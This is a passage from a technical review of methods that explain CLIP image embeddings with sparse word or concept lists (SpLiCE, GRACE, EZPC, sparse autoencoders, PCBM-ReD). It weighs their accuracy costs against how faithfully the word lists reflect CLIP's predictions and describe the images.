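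1. It computes the cosine similarity α_i between the image embedding and the text embedding c_i of every word.
2. A small neural network takes the image embedding and gives each word a factor g_i between 0 and 1, which multiplies α_i.
3. A softmax function turns these products into positive weights w_i that add up to 1.
4. The weighted sum of the words, rotated by a learned matrix Q, becomes the reconstruction:

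ẑ = Q (Σ w_i c_i)

The factors in step 2 reduce repetition among the strongest words for a class. Peirone and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into 120 groups of related words, such as "kitchen" and "small kitchen". With the factors, the 25 strongest words for an ImageNet class came from a median of 16 groups, compared with 9 without them.

Training combines four objectives. The first makes each reconstruction more similar to its own image embedding than to those of other images. The second preserves similarities between images, so if the embeddings of two photographs have a cosine similarity of 0.8, their reconstructions should too. The third concentrates the weights on few words. The fourth rewards similar weights for images in the same category and different ones for images in different categories.

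For the image experiments, the fourth objective uses the ImageNet class labels as its categories. GRACE's ImageNet accuracy therefore benefits from labels that zero-shot CLIP doesn't use, even though both classify by comparing embeddings with class prompts. GRACE wasn't trained on the other two datasets in the table.

| Dataset | CLIP ViT-B/32 | GRACE | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.92% | 48.04% | 13.9 |
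| Food101 | 80.88% | 62.67% | 18.2 |
| Flowers102 | 63.39% | 32.14% | 31.3 |

GRACE scored about 5 points higher than SpLiCE on ImageNet in the same tests, but it lost more than a fifth of CLIP's accuracy there and about half on flowers. It was also less accurate on ImageNet than EXPLAIN-R, an earlier method that finds concepts in machine-written captions of each image. EXPLAIN-R reached 50.77%, and 52.51% when Peirone and colleagues replaced the captions with similarities between image and word embeddings. GRACE was more accurate than both versions on food and flowers.

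### What the rotation recovers

One of GRACE's video experiments comes close to separating the effect of fixed word vectors from the effect of using few words. Peirone and colleagues trained GRACE with four rules for the word vectors and tested it on EgoMCQ, the task of matching a description to one of five clips. They also measured how similar the word weights were for pairs of videos and checked how well these similarities agreed with human ratings.

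| Word vectors | Accuracy, clips from different videos | Accuracy, clips from the same video | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 75.93% | 32.59% | 0.539 |
| Rotated together (GRACE) | 81.35% | 35.43% | 0.510 |
| Transformed by any linear map | 81.33% | 36.08% | 0.483 |
| Transformed by a small neural network | 81.12% | 36.15% | 0.479 |
| Full embedding, no decomposition | 84.88% | 37.64% | – |

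With fixed word vectors, the decomposition loses 9.0 points of accuracy on clips from different videos. The rotation reduces the loss to 3.5 points. More flexible transformations add little accuracy and lower agreement with human ratings.

This probably overstates the cost of using fixed words, because GRACE doesn't subtract the averages, so its fixed version has to work within the narrow cone of uncentred text embeddings. SpLiCE, which also uses fixed words but does subtract the averages, reached 79.0% on the same task. Its improvement over GRACE's fixed version is more than half of the gain from the rotation, and centring may account for much of it.

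The rotation keeps the angles between words, so "puppy" stays closer to "dog" than to "kettle". But it changes the similarity between words and class prompts, because GRACE doesn't rotate the prompts. Word i contributes w_i (Q c_i · t_k) to class k instead of w_i (c_i · t_k), so the contribution of "tusk" to "elephant" depends on what Q learned as well as on CLIP's own similarity between the two texts. A rotation of a 512-dimensional space has 130,816 adjustable parameters, which gives training a lot of freedom to change these similarities.

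GRACE also gives up exact zeros, because a softmax gives every word at least a tiny weight. With a video vocabulary of 2,139 words, the 50 largest weights added up to 0.73. Cutting the vocabulary to 343 words raised the total for the top 50 to 0.99, but lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.563 to 0.514. Peirone and colleagues don't report this total for images, so the 48.04% accuracy on ImageNet can't be matched to a number of words.

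### EZPC adjusts every concept vector

EZPC doesn't rebuild the image embedding at all. It scores the image and the class prompt on the same concepts and adds up the products:

score_k = Σ (x · a_j)(t_k · a_j)

Here x is the image embedding, t_k is the embedding of the prompt for class k, and a_j is the learned vector for concept j. If both the image and the prompt "cardinal" score high on "a red head", that concept adds a lot to the score for "cardinal".

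The vectors a_j start as the CLIP text embeddings of concepts that GPT-3 wrote for label-free CBM. There are 4,751 for ImageNet, and the other datasets add their own concepts to this list. Training then minimises

L = L_match + λ L_recon

The matching loss, L_match, is the mean squared difference between the learned vectors and the original text embeddings, so it keeps each vector close to the embedding of its concept's name. The reconstruction loss, L_recon, compares the class probabilities computed from the concept scores with those computed from CLIP's own scores, and is zero when they are identical. The factor λ balances the two losses and is unrelated to the lasso penalty.

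Training uses images and class names but no labels, and it sees only 80% of the classes. The table gives the same harmonic means as in the SpLiCE comparison, with the RN50 backbone:

| Dataset | CLIP | EZPC | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.408 | 0.403 | 0.5 |
| CUB | 0.474 | 0.465 | 0.9 |
| Places365 | 0.362 | 0.352 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.693 | 0.682 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet-1k | 0.530 | 0.481 | 4.9 |

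The CUB result stands out because SpLiCE lost 40 points there. The projection also transfers to new tasks. After training only on ImageNet-100, EZPC identified bird species with 46.1% accuracy, compared with 47.1% for CLIP. EZPC takes 5.9 milliseconds per image, including CLIP's computation, while SpLiCE takes 339.

EZPC has no sparsity term, however. Ozdemir and colleagues counted a concept as active if its product for an image and class was above 0.01, and found a mean of 490 and a median of 190 active concepts per image on ImageNet-100. They argue that sparsity is unnecessary because a reader can look at the ten largest products, but removing those ten changed only 16.9% of the predictions. For most images, the concepts the reader doesn't see are enough to produce the same prediction.

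A smaller list of concepts does cost accuracy. With randomly chosen subsets of the ImageNet concepts, the harmonic mean on ImageNet-100 fell as follows:

| Concepts in total | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,751 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZPC | 0.558 | 0.634 | 0.672 | 0.680 | 0.682 |

With 250 concepts, accuracy is 13.5 points lower than CLIP's. These counts are for the whole vocabulary, so even the smallest vocabulary has about ten times as many concepts as a readable description of one image.

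### Do EZPC's concepts keep their meaning?

EZPC can be accurate even if its concepts aren't meaningful, for the same reason as the dense bottleneck that Sammani and colleagues tested. If the vectors a_j are the columns of a matrix A, the score for class k is x · (AAᵀ t_k). This score ranks the classes exactly as CLIP does when AAᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix. The reconstruction loss trains AAᵀ to act like such a matrix on the training images and classes, and only the matching loss links the vectors to their names.

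The two losses conflict. On ImageNet-100, the harmonic mean was 0.358 at λ = 0.01, 0.630 at 0.1 and 0.682 at 1. From λ = 10 upward it was about 0.69, the same as CLIP's. At λ = 100, Ozdemir and colleagues found unrelated concepts among the strongest ones for an image, so they chose λ = 1 for most datasets. They used λ = 5 for CUB and Places365, which gave names less influence on the concept vectors.

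Without any training, EZPC scored 1.3% on the 80 training classes of ImageNet-100 and zero on the other 20. A classifier that gives every image the same label would do equally well, since one class in 80 is 1.25%. The large component that all text embeddings share could cause this. It would add nearly the same amount to every concept's score, so the class prompt closest to the average concept would score highest for every image. Centring might have fixed much of this without training, but the experiments don't include this.

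After training, the vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.65 with the text embeddings of their own names. Ozdemir and colleagues take this as evidence that the concepts keep their meaning, but the text embeddings of two different concepts have an average similarity of 0.69, so a similarity of 0.65 does not show that a vector still represents the concept it is named after. The similarities all lie between 0.56 and 0.82, which would be consistent with training having changed all the vectors in largely the same way and left their differences intact. A better test would subtract the averages and check whether each vector is closer to its own name than to the others.

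The examples give some support to the concept names. The images with the highest scores for "large wings" show birds. For pictures of the indigo bunting, a small blue songbird, the strongest response to "a blue-gray body" fell on the bird in 97% of images. But the explanation for "sea" includes "a hammock" in pictures without one, and the explanation for the cardinal includes "a pack of dholes", a kind of wild dog. EZPC appears to mix what CLIP associates with a class and what the photograph shows.

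### Sparse autoencoders and DN-CBM

A sparse autoencoder learns the concept vectors from the embeddings themselves. It gives each concept j a strength

s_j = max(0, e_j · x)

and rebuilds the embedding as

x̂ = Σ s_j p_j

Training chooses the vectors e_j, which detect the concepts, and p_j, which rebuild the embedding. It minimises

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σ s_j

Like SpLiCE's lasso, a sparse autoencoder trades reconstruction accuracy for shorter lists of concepts. Unlike SpLiCE, it learns its dictionary and computes all the concept strengths for a new image in a single step. It usually has more concepts than the embedding has dimensions, so that each concept can represent something specific.

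*Discover-then-Name* trained such autoencoders on CC3M, a collection of about 3 million captioned images, without using the captions. For CLIP's RN50, the autoencoder had 8,192 concepts. The method names each concept after whichever of 20,000 common English words has the text embedding closest to p_j, then trains a linear classifier to predict the class from the concept strengths. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe on the full embedding, then that of DN-CBM.

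| Backbone | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 73.3% / 72.9% | 53.4% / 53.5% | 88.7% / 87.6% | 70.3% / 67.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.2% / 79.5% | 55.1% / 55.1% | 96.2% / 96.0% | 83.1% / 82.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | 83.9% / 83.6% | 55.6% / 55.6% | 98.0% / 98.1% | 87.5% / 86.0% |

Accuracy drops by at most 2.8 points, and hardly at all on Places365. A single autoencoder per backbone worked for all four datasets, so the concepts didn't have to be relearned for each task.

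These accuracies come from settings chosen for accuracy. The RN50 autoencoder had the weakest sparsity penalty and the largest dictionary of those tested. *Discover-then-Name* also relates accuracy to the number of concepts needed to reach 90% of a class score, and reports that very few concepts can be enough, with a small loss of accuracy. De Santis and colleagues found a much larger loss on ImageNet. With five concepts contributing to each decision, accuracy was 19 points below the table's figure for ViT-B/16 and 26 points below it for RN50. Learning the dictionary therefore doesn't remove the loss from using very few concepts, at least in this model.

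Waterbirds-100 is an easier task with two classes, landbirds and waterbirds. In the training pictures, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, but the test pictures also include the opposite combinations. A DN-CBM with five concepts per class reached 82.8% accuracy. Its landbird concepts included "sparrow", "crow" and "forest", and its waterbird concepts included "gull", "ducks" and "beach". Keeping only the concepts named after birds raised overall accuracy to 89.4%, and accuracy for waterbirds on land from 57.5% to 71.3%, so the names were accurate enough in this case for a person to find and remove a misleading cue.

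### When a learned concept has no good name

DN-CBM gives up fixed word meanings more completely than GRACE or EZPC, because its vectors never start from words. It names each vector with the closest available word, which may be a poor match. In a study with 22 participants, *Discover-then-Name* found that concepts whose vectors closely matched a word usually had a clear common theme in the images that activated them most strongly, while poorly matched concepts often had none. For example, the images for one autoencoder concept, named "specified", had no obvious connection.

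The vocabulary also limits the names. Two concepts were both named "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Without "bridge" in the vocabulary, their names became "prague" and "lisbon", since Prague has a famous arch bridge and Lisbon a famous suspension bridge. A reader who saw "lisbon" in the explanation of a photograph of a suspension bridge in San Francisco could wrongly conclude that the photograph was taken in Lisbon.

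The learned concepts matched human labels slightly less reliably than direct comparison with words did. On scene photographs labelled from a set of 102 attributes, the overlap between predicted and labelled attributes was low for both methods, at 18.3% for the autoencoder and 22.0% for CLIP's similarities between images and attribute names. Overlap here is the number of attributes in both sets divided by the number in either.

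*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) limits the number of concepts directly. It uses an autoencoder with 49,152 concepts and keeps only the 1, 5, 10 or 50 that are active most often in a class's training images. CLIP then classifies the reconstructions zero-shot. With 10 and 50 concepts, accuracy exceeded that of the original embeddings on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, and on DTD, a set of textures. Some of this gain may come from information about the task that zero-shot CLIP doesn't have, because the training images determine which concepts are kept. The concepts are also chosen by class, so the results don't show that ten are enough to describe an individual photograph.

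### Getting images and texts to share concepts

Zero-shot classification with learned concepts is also difficult because an autoencoder trained on both images and texts often learns separate concepts for each type of input. A photograph of a dog might activate concept 12, while the caption "a dog" activates concept 807, even though CLIP places the two embeddings close together. The photograph's concepts then can't be used to match it to a caption or class prompt.

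Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that CLIP's embeddings don't make this split unavoidable. Suppose that a split dictionary describes every embedding exactly with at most K concepts and nonnegative weights, and that the embeddings of each image and its text have a positive similarity. Then another dictionary exists in which every image shares at least one concept with its text, and each description needs at most K + 1 concepts. The dictionary in the theorem isn't compact, because it has one additional entry for each image-text pair, so 3 million pairs would add 3 million entries.

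To learn a shared dictionary in practice, Kaushik and colleagues add a group-sparse loss for each pair:

L_gs = Σ √(z_i² + w_i²)

Here z_i and w_i are the strengths of concept i for the image and the text. If the image and the text each have one concept with a strength of 1, the loss is √2 (about 1.41) when the concepts match and 2 when they differ. Training therefore favors shared concepts. The autoencoder also keeps only the K largest strengths for each input, so a description contains at most K concepts.

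They report more shared concepts, fewer entries that never activate, and better zero-shot performance than with ordinary autoencoders. The method keeps descriptions sparse and nonnegative, but training it requires paired images and texts, and its concepts still have to be named afterwards.

### PCBM-ReD returns to fixed phrases

PCBM-ReD uses an autoencoder only to find a suitable vocabulary. The final decomposition uses the CLIP text embeddings of ordinary phrases, as SpLiCE does with words. The method has four steps:

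1. A sparse autoencoder learns recurring features from the training images of the task.
2. A vision-language model describes the 20 images in which each feature is strongest. A second language model turns the descriptions into phrases and rates their usefulness for the task from 1 to 10. Only phrases rated above 6 remain.
3. A greedy algorithm selects the phrases that together best rebuild the image embeddings. It skips any phrase whose embedding is a combination of those already selected.
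4. Orthogonal matching pursuit, the method behind IP-OMP, decomposes each image into the selected phrases. Either the class prompts or a trained linear layer then classifies the reconstruction.

The decomposition loses practically no accuracy, even though the phrase embeddings stay fixed. With the ViT-L/14 backbone, its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 72.89%, compared with 72.90% for CLIP. Its average over 11 datasets was 69.73%, compared with 69.69% for CLIP.

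The near-perfect accuracy is explained by the number of phrases used. For each image, Gong and colleagues searched for the best number of nonzero weights starting at 650, and ViT-L/14 embeddings have only 768 dimensions. With so many signed weights, even random directions could closely reconstruct the embeddings, so the accuracy isn't evidence that the phrases describe the image.

PCBM-ReD therefore keeps fixed word meanings but gives up short lists and nonnegative weights. Its explanations show the three phrases that contribute most to a class score. In a survey with 39 responses, people generally rated these explanations higher than LaBo's, except for food. However, those three make up less than 0.5% of the phrases in the decomposition, and they can be inaccurate. The three for a Tibetan terrier included "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", which describes the breed poorly.

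With a trained classifier, PCBM-ReD averaged 86.97% accuracy, against 87.38% for a linear probe. The probe used CLIP's image features from before their projection into the space shared with text, while PCBM-ReD used the projected embeddings, so the comparison isn't fully matched. This difference may be why PCBM-ReD scored higher than the probe on ImageNet (84.48% against 83.90%).

Shorter vocabularies worked fairly well with a trained classifier. Gong and colleagues varied the total number of phrases and averaged accuracy over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB. Accuracy nearly levelled off at 300 phrases and was still reasonable at 50, though they show these results only as a curve. A person could inspect 50 phrases for a whole task, but training a classifier on their weights leaves room for information leakage.

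## Whether few-word predictions are faithful

"Faithful" has at least three meanings in research on concept explanations. It can mean that a prediction depends only on the listed words, that the prediction matches the one CLIP makes from the full embedding, or that the words correctly describe the image. A bottleneck can have one of these properties without the others.

Suppose CLIP correctly classifies a photograph of a husky in daylight as "Siberian husky", but SpLiCE describes it with "wolf" and "moonlight", and the reconstruction from those words is classified as "timber wolf". This prediction depends only on the words, but it disagrees with CLIP's, and neither word is true of the photograph. In the worked example, "dog" and "grass" were true of the picture of the Boston bull, but they also led to a different class from CLIP's.

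Published definitions of faithfulness differ. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) uses a common definition, that an explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. For a concept bottleneck, it sets two conditions: the model must detect the concepts correctly, and the concept scores must contain nothing beyond the concepts' meaning. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) considers only whether the concepts are true. It calls a concept layer faithful if its scores have the smallest possible expected error, relative to the true concepts, on the task's images. This definition excludes class accuracy because a trained classifier can do well even with random concepts.

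Neither definition requires a concept bottleneck to agree with another model, since the bottleneck usually replaces the original network. But when someone uses SpLiCE to explain what CLIP did, its predictions must also agree with CLIP's.

### What the prediction depends on

With SpLiCE's zero-shot classifier, two images with the same words and weights always get the same class. Before the final rescaling, the score of class A minus the score of class B is

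Σ w_i c_i · (t_A − t_B) + μ_img · (t_A − t_B)

The sum is the contribution of the words. The last term, the fixed offset from the image average, is the same for every picture, but it can decide the class. If the words favor "husky" by 0.03 and the offset favors "wolf" by 0.04, the prediction is "wolf". Showing each class's offset next to the words would let a reader see this. Bhalla and colleagues don't report how often the offset decides a prediction.

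A word's effect depends on the class prompts as well as its weight. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that a faithfulness test should combine the parts of an explanation in a very simple way, because a person has to do the same calculation mentally. Readers can't do this with a list of SpLiCE weights, but they could if the list gave each word's contribution to the choice between classes A and B, w_i c_i · (t_A − t_B), because they would only have to add the numbers up.

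For their example images, Bhalla and colleagues also show only the top 7 words of decompositions that contain 7 to 20 words, so the prediction can depend on words the reader never sees.

### Removing and adding words

Interventions test whether the listed words affect predictions as expected. When Bhalla and colleagues deleted "glasses" and "eyewear" from the CelebA decompositions, a probe on the word weights lost more accuracy at detecting glasses than zero-shot classification did.

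| Classifier | Glasses, before and after | Gender, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot SpLiCE | 0.88 / 0.69 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| Probe on word weights | 0.88 / 0.59 | 0.89 / 0.85 |

Both classifiers lost much more accuracy on glasses than on gender, so the two words mainly affect the task they name. But both still did better than chance on glasses, so when "glasses" is at the top of a list, the word matters to the prediction but doesn't account for all of it.

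A similar edit reduced a bias in a bird classifier. In the Waterbirds dataset, landbirds mostly appear on land, and a probe on SpLiCE's word weights recognised only 48% of waterbirds photographed on land. Bhalla and colleagues removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every two-word entry containing "forest". Accuracy on those waterbirds rose to 60%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell only from 98% to 97%. The probe had evidently used the background words.

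Yamaguchi and colleagues ran a broader deletion test with Z-CBM, their method that describes each image with hundreds of phrases. They deleted a growing share of the phrases for bird photographs and measured accuracy. Accuracy dropped sharply after a few deletions when they started with the largest weights, but declined slowly and steadily when they started with the smallest. Phrases with larger weights therefore matter more to the predictions, though the steady decline shows that those with small weights also contribute.

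They also tested insertion by adding attributes that human annotators had assigned to the birds, refitting the weights without the lasso penalty, and classifying the images again. Accuracy rose with the number of attributes added, and they conclude that people can correct the model by supplying true concepts. But an unpenalised fit gets at least as close to the image embedding when it has more vectors, whether or not the attributes they represent are true. Inserting the same number of false attributes would show how much of the gain came from the attributes being true.

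The effect of deleting a word depends on how evenly the weights are spread. Peirone and colleagues compared pairs of similar videos by their word weights, deleted one word, rescaled the other weights and compared the videos again. In their examples, the similarity dropped sharply with SpLiCE because it puts most of its weight on a few words. The similarity hardly changed with GRACE, their trained decomposition.

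Deleting a word can reduce the similarity of two videos more when their lists share fewer words. Suppose similarity is the total weight that the two lists share. If both lists give "kitchen" a weight of 0.6 and share no other words, the similarity is 0.6, and deleting "kitchen" from one list reduces it to zero. If each list instead has ten equally weighted words, six of them shared, the similarity is also 0.6, but deleting a shared word from one list reduces it only to 0.5.

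Peirone and colleagues consider this sensitivity a weakness, since one wrongly missing word can make two similar videos look unrelated. But it is also evidence that the top word matters. They show only selected pairs of videos and give no average over the dataset, so we don't know how large the drop in similarity typically is.

### What deletion cannot show

Kumar and Ahuja consider deletion tests unreliable for two reasons. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, or may affect other concepts. The edited representation may also be unlike any the network produces from real images, and a nonlinear network can behave unpredictably on such inputs.

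The incomplete removal of glasses from the CelebA faces is an example of the first problem. The second problem matters less for SpLiCE's own classifier, which is linear except for a rescaling that affects all classes equally. Deleting word i lowers the unscaled score of class k by exactly w_i (c_i · t_k), no matter how unusual the edited embedding is.

The result still provides little evidence about CLIP itself, because the edit happens after the image network has finished. One could test whether CLIP relied on the glasses by removing them from the photograph and checking whether the weight of "glasses" and the class score both fall.

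Some deletion tests are almost impossible to fail. EZPC, a method by Ozdemir and colleagues, computes a class score by adding up one product per concept. They test it by removing the largest products and measuring how far the score drops. The drop equals the sum of the removed products, so a large drop shows only that the score is concentrated in a few concepts, which could also happen with random concept vectors. Counting how many predictions change is a better test. Removing the ten largest products changed the prediction for only about one image in six.

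### Agreement with CLIP

Agreement with CLIP is the share of images for which the reconstruction and the full embedding give the same class:

agreement = images with the same prediction / all images

The measure does not depend on whether the shared prediction is correct. Peirone and colleagues report it for SpLiCE, GRACE and the caption-based method EXPLAIN-R. The retrieval rows presumably give the share of searches with the same top result.

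| Task | SpLiCE | EXPLAIN-R | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 51.33% | 50.19% | 60.15% |
| Food101 | 51.80% | 45.81% | 66.83% |
| Flowers102 | 26.12% | 16.59% | 41.78% |
| Flickr30k, image to caption | 40.25% | 44.48% | 55.24% |
| Flickr30k, caption to image | 40.50% | 42.52% | 51.77% |
| MSCOCO, image to caption | 38.12% | 46.72% | 54.78% |
| MSCOCO, caption to image | 38.26% | 39.68% | 47.36% |
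| EgoMCQ, five video clips | 70.36% | 63.70% | 77.86% |

SpLiCE gives the same ImageNet class as CLIP for barely half the images, and the same type of flower for about a quarter. Agreement is highest on EgoMCQ, which has only five options. In retrieval, agreement rises to between 80% and 86% when CLIP's first choice only has to be among SpLiCE's top ten results. The number of words per image is unknown here too, so the image figures can't be matched to a list of ten or 20 words.

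SpLiCE changes many more of CLIP's predictions than its loss of accuracy suggests. On ImageNet, SpLiCE was 19 points less accurate than CLIP, but the two gave different answers for about 49 of every 100 images. The other 30 or so changes had no net effect on accuracy, either because SpLiCE replaced one wrong class with another or because newly correct predictions cancelled out newly wrong ones.

Agreement can improve much more than accuracy. When Peirone and colleagues chose EXPLAIN-R's concepts by their similarity to the image embedding instead of from captions, ImageNet accuracy rose by less than 2 points, but agreement rose by more than 17, from 50.19% to 67.72%. This is likely because the captions come from a separate model, which makes its own mistakes and also detects things that CLIP doesn't.

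When a few-word prediction corrects one of CLIP's errors, the disagreement is harmless to a user who only wants correct labels. It is a problem for a user who wants to know why CLIP made the error, because the words don't reproduce the error and so can't explain it.

The published figures imply that SpLiCE repeated between 22% and 61% of CLIP's errors on ImageNet. SpLiCE was correct on 42.9% of the images and agreed with CLIP on 51.3%, so the two must have made the same mistake on at least 8.4%. CLIP was wrong on 38.1%, which gives the lower limit of 22%. Reaching the upper limit would require SpLiCE to choose CLIP's wrong class every time both were wrong. Even then, the words would lead to a different answer for about two in five of CLIP's errors.

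Agreement can also overstate how well the words represent CLIP, because it depends only on the top class. Suppose CLIP gives a photograph a probability of 0.50 for "husky", 0.45 for "wolf" and 0.05 for "truck". If the reconstruction gives 0.50 for "husky", 0.05 for "wolf" and 0.45 for "truck", the two still agree by this measure. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend comparing the scores of all classes.

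They also recommend checking that measured faithfulness falls as random concepts replace the real ones. Of the measures they compared, only their own passed this check. In the zero-shot tests by Bhalla and colleagues, random directions gave much lower accuracy than words, which suggests that SpLiCE would pass a similar check. Comparing agreement with CLIP for words and for random directions would test this directly.

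### Whether the words are true of the image

Bhalla and colleagues measured how well SpLiCE's words match human captions. They took the MSCOCO captions, removed function words such as "the" and embedded each remaining word with CLIP. They then calculated the Hausdorff distance between the caption words and all the words in the decomposition. In its standard form, this distance is

H(A, B) = max( max_a min_b d(a, b), max_b min_a d(a, b) )

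where A and B are the two sets and d(a, b) is the distance between two words. For every word, one finds the nearest word in the other set, and the largest of these distances is the result. A single stray word can therefore determine the score.

By this measure, centring the embeddings improved the match with captions and allowing negative weights made it worse. The measure is useful for comparing versions of SpLiCE, but it doesn't show how many of the words correctly describe the image. A caption such as "a dog catches a frisbee" doesn't mention grass, so "grass" could count against the decomposition even if the picture shows a lawn. The distances also come from CLIP's text embeddings, so if CLIP places "wolf" close to "husky", confusing the two adds little to the distance.

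The user study compared SpLiCE with label-free CBM and IP-OMP, using six concepts for each of 20 photographs. Participants compared two methods at a time and gave ratings from 1 to 5 for relevance to the image, relevance to the prediction and informativeness. SpLiCE did significantly better than both other methods on relevance to the image and informativeness, at a threshold of p = 0.01. Bhalla and colleagues report no significant advantage for relevance to the prediction.

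The ratings suggest that people find SpLiCE's words apt descriptions, at least for pictures that the model classified correctly. The study included no wrong predictions, which are the ones readers most need explained. Participants also couldn't see which concepts the classifier had used, so their ratings can't establish that a prediction depended on the words. SpLiCE may also have had an advantage because its vocabulary can contain class names, which label-free CBM filters out.

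Comparisons with human judgments of videos give some further support. Peirone and colleagues measured how similar two videos' word lists were and compared this with how similar people rated the videos. The average rank correlation was 0.509 for SpLiCE and 0.563 for GRACE. SpLiCE's correlation was highest for the main objects (0.621) and lowest for the location (0.437), which fits its preference for nouns. This evidence is indirect, because a word that is wrong for both videos still makes their lists more alike.

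### Concept accuracy on birds

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the concepts more directly, against human labels for 312 bird attributes. The original concept bottleneck model scored 71.6%, Z-CBM 60.5% and CDM 45.6%. Z-CBM scored higher than CDM despite having no training on birds, so training for class accuracy doesn't necessarily make the concepts more accurate. The percentages are hard to interpret because Yamaguchi and colleagues don't define the measure. It must be something other than the ordinary share of correct yes-or-no answers. Most of the 312 attributes are absent from any one bird, since a bird has only one bill shape, for instance, and always answering "absent" would probably be right about 90% of the time.

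The labels also limit what the test can show, because some of a model's apparent mistakes may be annotation errors. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the datasets in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. 72 of the papers used these bird photographs, and the review lists their attribute labels as noisy, incomplete and partly subjective.

This experiment didn't include SpLiCE, and Z-CBM is an imperfect substitute because it allows negative weights and uses a far weaker sparsity penalty. No one has measured what share of SpLiCE's words are true of the individual picture they describe. Annotators could do so by marking each word in a sample of decompositions as true or false.

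### Words that are false but informative

A word can misdescribe a photograph but still accurately reflect how CLIP represents it. Bhalla and colleagues found that "doll" was the seventh most common word for ImageNet's kimono class, although all the photographs show real people. They take this as a sign of bias in CLIP or in the captions it learned from. Peirone and colleagues found similar associations with GRACE, where "Tokyo" was the strongest concept for rickshaws, and "chile" and "indonesia" were among the strongest for volcanoes.

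If CLIP associates kimonos with dolls, a decomposition without "doll" would describe the photographs better but CLIP worse. A method that scores well with human raters therefore isn't necessarily the best one for finding biases. The appearance of "doll" doesn't prove a bias either, since the lasso may have selected it only to fit part of the embedding that no better word matched.

Schmalwasser and colleagues distinguish random errors in concept labels from systematic ones. When a concept layer learns from many labelled images, random errors can cancel out, but systematic ones, such as always labelling "sky" and "clouds" together, distort what it learns.

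The same reasoning applies to word lists averaged over many images. Bhalla and colleagues decomposed photographs of cars from 1991 to 2012 and found that the weights of "convertible" and "yellow" generally rose and fell with the true share of such cars each year. This result supports using SpLiCE to summarise a dataset, because averaging removes many accidental errors. It is weaker evidence about a single photograph, where those errors are not averaged out. Averaging does not remove systematic errors, which is why "doll" still appears in the summary for a whole class.

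### Whether the discarded part is noise

SpLiCE's reconstructions often have a low cosine similarity with the original embeddings. Bhalla and colleagues argue that the words capture an image's meaning and that the missing part is mostly non-semantic noise, which in their theoretical account includes camera orientation and lighting. If they are right, a poor reconstruction isn't a failure of faithfulness, because the words aren't meant to represent the missing part.

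The best support for this view comes from tasks such as STL10 and SUN397, where replacing the embedding with 20 to 35 words lowered accuracy by at most about a point. The information those words left out was therefore of little use for telling the classes apart.

The argument doesn't hold for finer distinctions. Adding names such as "red-breasted merganser" to the vocabulary substantially raised ImageNet accuracy without lengthening the lists, so the original reconstruction had discarded information about species, which is clearly part of a picture's meaning. Random noise could explain the net loss of 19 points on ImageNet only if it were large enough to overturn many of CLIP's correct predictions.

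The lasso's shrinkage also leaves some meaning in the residual, the part that SpLiCE discards. If "dog" is in the list and λ is 0.2, the residual still has a dot product of 0.2 with "dog".

The boundary between semantic and non-semantic information is also unclear in the examples. SpLiCE described one photograph as a "macro shot" and another as "blackandwhite bw". Bhalla and colleagues count this as a success because CLIP encodes perspective and lighting, although their theory classifies these kinds of features as noise. What SpLiCE discards seems to depend more on whether a suitable word exists and how large the penalty is than on whether the information has meaning.

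A direct test would be to train a linear probe on the discarded residual alone. If the probe predicted the classes no better than chance, the residual would be noise for that task, at least for a linear classifier. If it could distinguish mergansers from other ducks, the residual would contain meaning that the words don't capture. The changed predictions make the second outcome more likely on ImageNet.

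### When similar words compete

A faithful description should not change completely because of a trivial change to the image. Similar words make this hard to guarantee. Suppose the vectors for "husky" and "wolf" have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and no other word matters. With b₁ and b₂ as the dot products of the two words with the image, and b₁ the larger, the lasso keeps the weaker word only if

b₂ − λ > 0.8 (b₁ − λ)

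Suppose λ is 0.2. If "husky" has a dot product of 0.40 and "wolf" has one of 0.35, the condition fails because 0.15 is less than 0.16, so "husky" gets a weight of 0.20 and "wolf" gets none. If a slightly different crop of the photograph reverses the two dot products, "wolf" gets a weight of 0.20 and "husky" gets none. If the dot products are 0.38 for "husky" and 0.37 for "wolf", both words appear, with weights of about 0.12 and 0.07.

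The word contributions before and after the swap still have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so the prediction may well stay the same if the classes are "dog sled" and "snowmobile". The explanation changes more than the prediction does. This is harmless when the lasso swaps "sofa" for "couch", but not when it swaps "husky" for "wolf", because those words have different meanings.

The lasso does reduce repetition. Yamaguchi and colleagues used SigLIP to measure how similar the ten most heavily weighted phrases for an image were to each other. The average similarity was 0.56 with the lasso and 0.74 with ordinary linear regression. A list with fewer near-synonyms is easier to read, but readers can't see the close alternatives that the lasso dropped.

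The closest thing to a stability test was done on text. In *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) applied SpLiCE's decomposition to class prompts before and after prompt learning, which uses labelled images to adjust the vectors behind a prompt. On average over 11 datasets, only 1.6 of the ten most heavily weighted words stayed in the top ten, and 6.8 fell below rank 100. For the farmland class in satellite images, "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top ten, while "defend" and "baseman" entered it.

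Some of this change must come from prompt learning, which alters the embeddings. Datasets whose word lists changed more also tended to gain more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.64, though one dataset with an extreme gain may have influenced that figure. But Kamiya and colleagues warn that correlated words can replace one another in the lasso solution, so part of the change may be instability, and their experiment can't separate this from the effect of prompt learning.

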